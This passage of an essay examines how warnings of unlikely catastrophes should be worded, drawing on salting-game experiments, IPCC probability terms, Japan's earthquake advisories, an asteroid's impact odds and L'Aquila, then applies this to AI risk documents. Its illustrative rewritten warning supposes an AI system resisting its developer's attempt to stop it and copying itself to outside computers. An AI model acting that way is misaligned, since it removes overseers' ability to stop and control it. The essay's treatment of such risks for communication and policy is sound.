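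Other people who issue or dismiss warnings have interests too. Luitjes complained about "AI security vendors", whose business grows when people fear attacks. Campaign groups need donations, and investors in AI, such as Guo, would lose from strict regulation. These interests are a reason to look for independent evidence, but they don't show that a claim is false. Dream, for example, also sells security products, but its report of 25 compromised servers was the most important discovery of the PHP episode.

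### How the public responds

Some critics object to warnings of extinction because they fear that these draw attention away from the harm AI does now. Loeb asks whether obvious existential risks might distract people from more ordinary dangers, such as the careless use of AI in banking, telecommunications and other essential services.

Hoes and Gilardi tested whether warnings about AI catastrophe distract people from AI's present harms in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, some participants read news headlines about AI catastrophe, while others read headlines about present harms, such as bias, or about benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. Every group worried more about present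 harms than about catastrophe.

These experiments are good evidence against a simple form of the distraction argument, because the samples were large and the researchers randomly assigned the headlines. But they measured what people said shortly after reading a few headlines. They did not test the effect on legislatures, which have limited time. A legislature that spends a year debating extinction may neglect discrimination by algorithms even if voters care about both.

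They also did not test the cry-wolf effect, because none of the participants saw a warning fail. Nobody appears to have tested directly whether failed AI warnings make people less responsive to later ones. Roose was only giving his impression when he remarked that people were starting to discount the predictions.

Polls give little sign that the public has lost patience with AI warnings after years without a catastrophe. According to the Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), 50% of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, up from 37% in 2021. Nearly all of the rise came by 2023, and the figure has barely changed since. If people had lost patience, concern should have fallen. But they had many other reasons to worry, including their jobs and their children's schooling, and these may have hidden a loss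 of trust in the more extreme warnings.

A direct test would not be difficult. Researchers could tell some participants about an AI warning that came to nothing and others about one that came true, then measure how both groups respond to a new warning from the same source or a different one. The PHP flaws offer a rougher test outside the laboratory. When someone next announces a critical flaw in widely used software, researchers could compare how long administrators take to install the fix with how long they took in October. A slower response would suggest that many of them, like Luitjes, regretted the time they spent on the October warning.

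## How to word a warning of an improbable catastrophe

Several of the AI warnings had no deadline or probability, so nobody can say whether they failed. Including them would make a warning easier to judge later, but people must also be able to understand the numbers and decide whether to act when the warning is issued.

### Numbers and words in experiments

In LeClerc and Joslyn's road-salting game, extra false alarms made students trust the advice a little less. Some students also saw the probability of frost each night, and Insurance Journal reports that this improved their decisions and compliance more than reducing the false alarms did. Among students whose computer recommended salting at the correct threshold of 20%, seeing the probability raised the compliance score from 1.11 to 1.20, where 1.00 means the advice had no influence. In an earlier version of the game, explaining why the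 advice would save money in the long run made no difference. The probability may have helped because a student who has read "20%" is not surprised by a night without frost.

Many agencies express probability in words instead of numbers. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) tested how 223 people in Illinois understood the probability terms used by the panel (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. The participants read sentences based on an IPCC report and estimated the probability each sentence was meant to convey. Some saw the words alone or with a separate table of definitions, while others saw a numerical range beside each word.

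| Term | IPCC's meaning | Median estimate without a range in the sentence | Median estimate with one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 33% | 17% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Very likely | Over 90% | 86% | 90% |

Without the ranges, the typical reader took both "very unlikely" and "unlikely" to mean one chance in three. People also differed widely, and a quarter of them read "very likely" as less than 70%. Researchers later found that people in 24 countries also read such phrases as closer to 50% than intended. The Toronto assessors' "very unlikely", which had no percentage attached, may therefore have sounded far more alarming to some readers than to others.

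Context also changes what probability words mean. *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability* describes an experiment in which everyone learned that a traveller had a 30% chance of catching mild malaria. People who thought the destination was Calcutta tended to call this "somewhat unlikely", while those who thought it was Honolulu preferred "quite unlikely". The Calcutta group also later remembered a higher probability. Readers cannot recover a probability from a word that the writer has adjusted to fit expectations.

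### Japan's Nankai Trough advisory

The Nankai Trough, off Japan's Pacific coast, produces earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more. In 2013 a government team estimated that the worst of them could kill up to 323,000 people, according to ABC News' *Japan's first-ever megaquake advisory brings worry and confusion*. On 8 August 2024, hours after a magnitude 7.1 earthquake at the western edge of the trough, the Japan Meteorological Agency issued its first advisory about a possible larger one. Officials had set the trigger in advance. An earthquake of magnitude 7.0 or more but below 8.0 in the expected source region leads to an "advisory", the lower of two alert levels, according to *On the alert issued on 8 August 2024* (2024).

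The agency wrote that the likelihood of a new major earthquake was "higher than normal", as translated in Gulf News' *Japan's 'megaquake' warning explained*. The numbers came separately, at a news conference that day, where the seismologist Naoshi Hirata put the chance at about one in several hundred for the next week or so and 70–80% over 30 years, according to Science News' *Why Japan issued its first-ever mega-earthquake alert*. Official guidelines imply about 0.4% for the week. Spread evenly, 70–80% over 30 years is roughly 0.1% a week, so the danger was perhaps four or five times its usual level but still very small.

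The government asked people to carry on with daily life while checking their preparations. Some towns closed their beaches, railways slowed or cancelled trains, shops sold out of water, and tourists cancelled bookings. No larger earthquake followed, and the special call for attention ended after a week.

For *Effectiveness Evaluation of the Nankai Trough Earthquake Extra Information*, Ohtani and Hayashi surveyed people online a few days after the advisory and compared 2,800 answers from seven prefectures with those from a similar survey in July 2023. The share who knew more than just the name of this kind of advisory rose from 45% to 77%. The share who thought it meant at least a 50% chance of a great earthquake within a week fell from 62% to 30%. But 63% still chose a chance of 10% or more, at least 25 times the official figure.

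Hindsight may also partly explain the improvement. Researchers at the University of Tokyo had surveyed people on 9–11 August, while the advisory was in force. About three quarters said they had thought an earthquake would happen, though most of these did not expect a large one. Officials and newspapers were already repeating the figure of one in several hundred by then. Ohtani and Hayashi suspect that the quiet week corrected people's beliefs more than the publicity did.

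About a quarter of Ohtani and Hayashi's respondents did nothing after the Nankai Trough earthquake advisory. Roughly the same share checked their emergency bags, and only 5% moved to a safer place to sleep. Ohtani and Hayashi conclude that the advisory did little for preparedness, but this is hard to establish because the government had also told people to live normally. A household that was already prepared could do nothing and still be following the advice. In Jiji Press' *20 Pct Take No Action over Nankai Trough Quake Warning* (2024), Naoya Sekiya of the University of Tokyo blamed the government's ambiguous message. He thought people had paid more attention to the permission to carry on than to the call for caution.

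Between the two surveys, the share of households storing drinking water also rose from 53% to 65%, and the share with an emergency bag from 37% to 47%. A deadly earthquake on the Noto peninsula in January 2024 may explain some of this.

The seismologist Manabu Hashimoto objected to the policy itself, telling The Japan Times (2024) that advisories at probabilities of about 0.5% could disrupt society needlessly and breed complacency, and that people should always be prepared. Under the cost–loss rule, his objection is stronger against closing beaches than against checking supplies. If the chance of the worst earthquake was 0.3 percentage points higher than usual during the advisory, expected deaths rose by about 1,000. This is an upper limit, since most Nankai earthquakes would be less deadly, but the risk easily justifies spending ten minutes on an emergency bag.

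### Two newer advisories in northern Japan

Japan has had a separate advisory system for its northern Pacific coast since December 2022. A magnitude 7.2 earthquake struck there two days before the March 2011 catastrophe, and nobody told residents that a larger one might follow. *Earthquake Advisory* (2026) records that the agency first used the system in December 2025 and used it again on 20 April 2026, when the advisory covered 182 municipalities.

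These warnings were clearer. In April, officials gave a 1% chance of a megaquake within about a week, according to AP (2026). Officials also made specific requests, asking people to sleep in their day clothes with shoes, a helmet and a bag beside the bed until the December advisory ended (Newsday, 2025). When the agency lifted the April advisory after a week, it still asked residents to prepare for a megaquake (Jiji Press, *Quake Advisory Lifted 1 Week after Major Temblor off Northeastern Japan*, 2026).

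Neither advisory preceded a megaquake. If the 1% estimate was right, there was a 98% chance of that result, and even 50 such advisories would have a 61% chance of passing without a megaquake. But the estimate describes what tends to follow any earthquake of magnitude 7 or more (Arab News, 2025), so seismologists can check it against past earthquakes instead of waiting for more advisories.

The city of Rikuzentakata surveyed its residents in June 2026, and *認知度は58％まで向上* (菅野, 2026), a local newspaper report, gives the results. Of those who replied, 58% had known of the advisory system before April, up from 39% in the survey after the first advisory, and 90% wanted it to continue. But 31% had taken no precautions, and the true figure may be higher because fewer than half of those invited took part. The head of the city's disaster bureau expected people to grow used to advisories that no disaster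 followed, and was watching whether they got into the habit of checking their supplies or of doing nothing.

### Why an asteroid's impact probability rises and then collapses

A Japanese advisory becomes less worrying as the days pass without an earthquake. The estimated probability of an asteroid impact changes because astronomers learn more about the asteroid's orbit, which itself hardly changes. Astronomers using a telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 in December 2024. It was probably 40 to 90 metres across, large enough to devastate a city. NASA's estimate of the chance that it would hit Earth on 22 December 2032 passed 1% in late January 2025, reached 3.1% on 18 February, and fell to about 0.004% within a week.

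The estimated chance that an asteroid will hit Earth normally changes as measurements improve, even though the asteroid has not changed course. Suppose astronomers' measurements place an asteroid somewhere along a line 1.3 million km long on the day it passes, with every point equally likely. Earth is about 13,000 km wide and lies on the line, so the chance of a collision is 1%. Better measurements then shorten the line to 430,000 km. The chance rises to 3% if Earth is still on the line and falls to zero if it isn't.

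Earth had one chance in three of remaining on the shorter line. If it did, the impact probability would rise to 3%, and if it didn't, the probability would fall to zero, so the average was still the original 1%. The average stays the same for any calibrated forecast, because forecasters who expected new data to raise their probability on average should have raised it already. A rise from 1% to 3% is therefore no reason to expect another rise, and at 3% the probability is still more likely to fall. If measurements shorten the line to 43,000 km, the probability has a 10% chance of jumping to 30% and a 90% chance of falling to zero.

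Out of 100 asteroids whose estimated chance of impact reaches 3%, about 97 should miss, so a miss does not show that the estimate was wrong. Asteroid 2024 YR4 reached level 3 on the 0-to-10 Torino scale for impact hazards. The standard description of that level states that new observations will most likely reduce the rating to zero, so people knew beforehand that the warning would probably be withdrawn.

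### The reassurance at L'Aquila

Officials can also make the opposite mistake and tell people that an unlikely disaster won't happen. Members of Italy's national commission on major risks met in L'Aquila on 31 March 2009, after months of small tremors there. According to the minutes, the seismologist Enzo Boschi thought a large earthquake unlikely in the short term but said that nobody could rule one out. In a television interview that day, Bernardo De Bernardinis, deputy head of the civil protection department, told residents that scientists saw no danger because the tremors were releasing energy, and he agreed that people could relax with a glass of wine.

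The earthquake struck six days later, at night. The reassurance was already wrong when officials gave it, because small tremors release far too little energy to prevent a large earthquake, and they slightly raise the chance of one. Relatives later testified that some victims would normally have gone outdoors after a strong tremor but stayed in bed because officials had calmed them.

In 2014 an appeal court cleared the six scientists convicted with De Bernardinis and cut his sentence to two years. Italy's Supreme Court upheld the ruling. The courts ultimately punished only the official who had falsely reassured the public, though many people remember the case as a trial of scientists for failing to predict an earthquake. Saying there is "no danger" also means forecasting a 0% chance, which a single earthquake can refute.

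Japan's experts came close to the same mistake in November 2026, after an earthquake in Aichi Prefecture injured 24 people. Their panel found no sign that a Nankai Trough earthquake had become more likely. News On Japan's *Major Earthquake Could Strike Japan at Any Time* quotes its chairman, Hirata, as going further and concluding that the Aichi earthquake "will not lead to" a megaquake. But he immediately added that a Nankai earthquake could still happen and that people should prepare, a warning nobody on Italian television had given the residents of L'Aquila.

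### The parts of a checkable warning

These cases suggest seven things that a warning should contain if people are to act on it now and judge it later.

| Part | Question it should answer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Event | How would an outsider know that it had happened? | An earthquake of magnitude 8 or more |
| Place and period | Where, and by when? | Japan's northern Pacific coast, within a week |
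| Probability or range | How likely is it, and how likely is it normally? | About 0.4% for the week after 8 August 2024, compared with 0.1% |
| Conditions | What does the probability depend on? | CDC's Ebola scenario applied only if nobody intervened |
| Action | Who should do what? | Sleep dressed, with shoes and a helmet by the bed |
| Cancellation | What evidence would lower or end the warning? | New measurements of an asteroid's orbit |
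| Review | Who will report the outcome, and when? | The fixed points for reassessment that the 1976 swine flu programme lacked |

A warning needs to define the event because vagueness about it can affect how people interpret the probability. Budescu and colleagues found that readers assigned "likely" a higher probability in a sentence about "the most extreme hot nights" than in one about sea level rising by no more than four metres. The two topics also differed in other ways, so vagueness may not fully explain the result.

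A warning's conditions matter most when the warning itself may change the outcome, as in the preparedness paradox. A warning about the next 20 years also needs a way to be cancelled before its end date if the evidence changes, whereas one about next week soon expires by itself.

### What two AI documents supply

The 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* are among the best-known public documents about the dangers of AI. More than 100 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wrote the report with the backing of over 30 countries.

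| Part | Extinction statement | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Human extinction, with no account of how | Several dangers, including a loss of control that people could not easily reverse |
| Period | None | None for a catastrophe, though it considers AI progress up to 2030 |
| Probability | None | None of its own; it notes that experts disagree |
| Conditions | None | Described in words, such as which abilities an AI system would need to escape control |
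| Action | Make the risk a "global priority" | Describes possible safeguards but recommends no policy |
| Cancellation | None | No stated test, though it points out where evidence is missing |
| Review | None | New editions, the first two about a year apart |

The statement includes only one and a half of the seven parts. The omissions were partly deliberate, because people who disagreed about dates, probabilities and policies could all sign a single sentence that left these out. The statement is good evidence that many prominent researchers were worried, but no outcome short of extinction could show whether they were right.

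The report is much more useful because readers can compare editions and see which dangers have grown. Its scope prevents it from recommending policies, which probably made it easier for so many governments to support. Within that scope, it could still add conditional forecasts, such as its authors' range of probabilities for a defined incident with and without a particular safeguard.

### A vague AI warning rewritten

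Nobody can check a warning like "AI could soon escape human control." A version with all seven parts might read as follows. Every number is invented for illustration.

> Between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2028, there is about a 3% chance (plausible range 1–8%) that an AI system anywhere will run for more than three days on computers outside its developer's control, after the developer has tried to stop it. This is six times our estimate for the previous two years. The chance is 1% if outside auditors test whether every leading developer can contain its new models before its staff use them, and 6% if they do not. We think there is a 60% chance that these audits will happen. We ask the developers to pay for the audits, which would cost about $50 million in total. We will withdraw this warning if two successive rounds of audits find that no model can copy itself to an outside computer. On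 31 January 2029 we will publish what happened, including any near misses.

The probabilities are consistent, because 60% of 1% plus 40% of 6% is 3%. Readers can also check whether the request is reasonable. The audits would lower the chance of an incident by five percentage points, so they are worth $50 million if an incident would do more than $1 billion of damage. The figures also help the two sides find where they disagree. Someone who thinks the audits would lower the chance by only a tenth as much would need to expect more than $10 billion of damage to think them worth the money.

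Two years without an incident would barely test the 3% estimate. That outcome would favour a sceptic's estimate of 0.1% by only 1.03 to 1, whereas an incident would favour the 3% estimate by 30 to 1. The audits would provide evidence sooner. If they repeatedly found that models could not copy themselves, the organisation would have to withdraw its warning or explain why it had broken its promise.

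The rewritten version also covers less than the original. A system that ran for three days on someone else's computers might do no harm, and people who fear extinction care about what would happen next. A more precise event is easier to check but often further from the catastrophe, so the organisation should also explain how much such an incident would change its estimate of the larger danger.

### Objections to giving numbers

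One objection to using numbers is that "3%" looks like a measurement when it may be a guess. The IPCC chose words partly for this reason. But a range can show uncertainty without leaving readers to guess what a word means, and readers notice how wide it is. When Budescu and colleagues put a narrower range beside "very unlikely", a typical reader thought the phrase could mean values spanning 12 percentage points instead of 20. Budescu (2016) advised the IPCC to let its authors narrow the standard range wherever their evidence allowed. Estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe run from about 0.1% to above 50%, so an honest range may be too wide to be much use. In that case, an organisation could publish the estimates with the names of the people who made them, and state which measures would be worthwhile even at the lowest estimate.

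People may also take a small number to mean that they are safe. Another version of the salting game, with 286 students, supports this. On one night there was a chance of extreme cold, and special protection was worth buying if that chance was about 17% or more. Some students saw only a forecast temperature. Others also saw either the probability of extreme cold or its odds compared with a typical winter night. The table shows how many bought the protection.

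| Chance of extreme cold | Temperature only | With the probability | With the relative odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28% | 15% | 41% |
| 17% | 38% | 17% | 65% |
| 24% | 74% | 18% | 91% |
| 31% | 83% | 29% | 91% |

When the probability was 24%, protection was clearly worth buying, but fewer than one in five of the students who saw that probability bought it. Those who saw only a forecast of bitter cold did much better. Relative odds, such as "9.5 times greater" than on a typical winter night, persuaded nearly everyone to buy protection, but also led 41% to buy it at 10%, when it was a waste of money. Each figure is based on only about 24 students, but the differences are large.

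This is a serious problem for catastrophe warnings, which nearly always involve small probabilities. The obvious remedy is to give the probability, the normal level and the recommended action together. No group in this experiment saw all three, so the remedy is untested for rare events. But for ordinary frost, students who saw both a probability and a recommendation made fewer mistakes than those who saw neither.

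A third objection is that conditions and ranges make a warning less urgent. That is probably true, and for a tsunami already on its way the right message is "run". But urgency fades quickly anyway. More than half of the people in Ohtani and Hayashi's survey had stopped feeling in danger within three days of the Nankai advisory, although officials had asked for a week of attention. Nobody can keep the public alarmed about AI for decades. Anyone warning of a danger that may last that long should ask for measures that keep working after people lose interest, such as a law, a stockpile or a routine audit.
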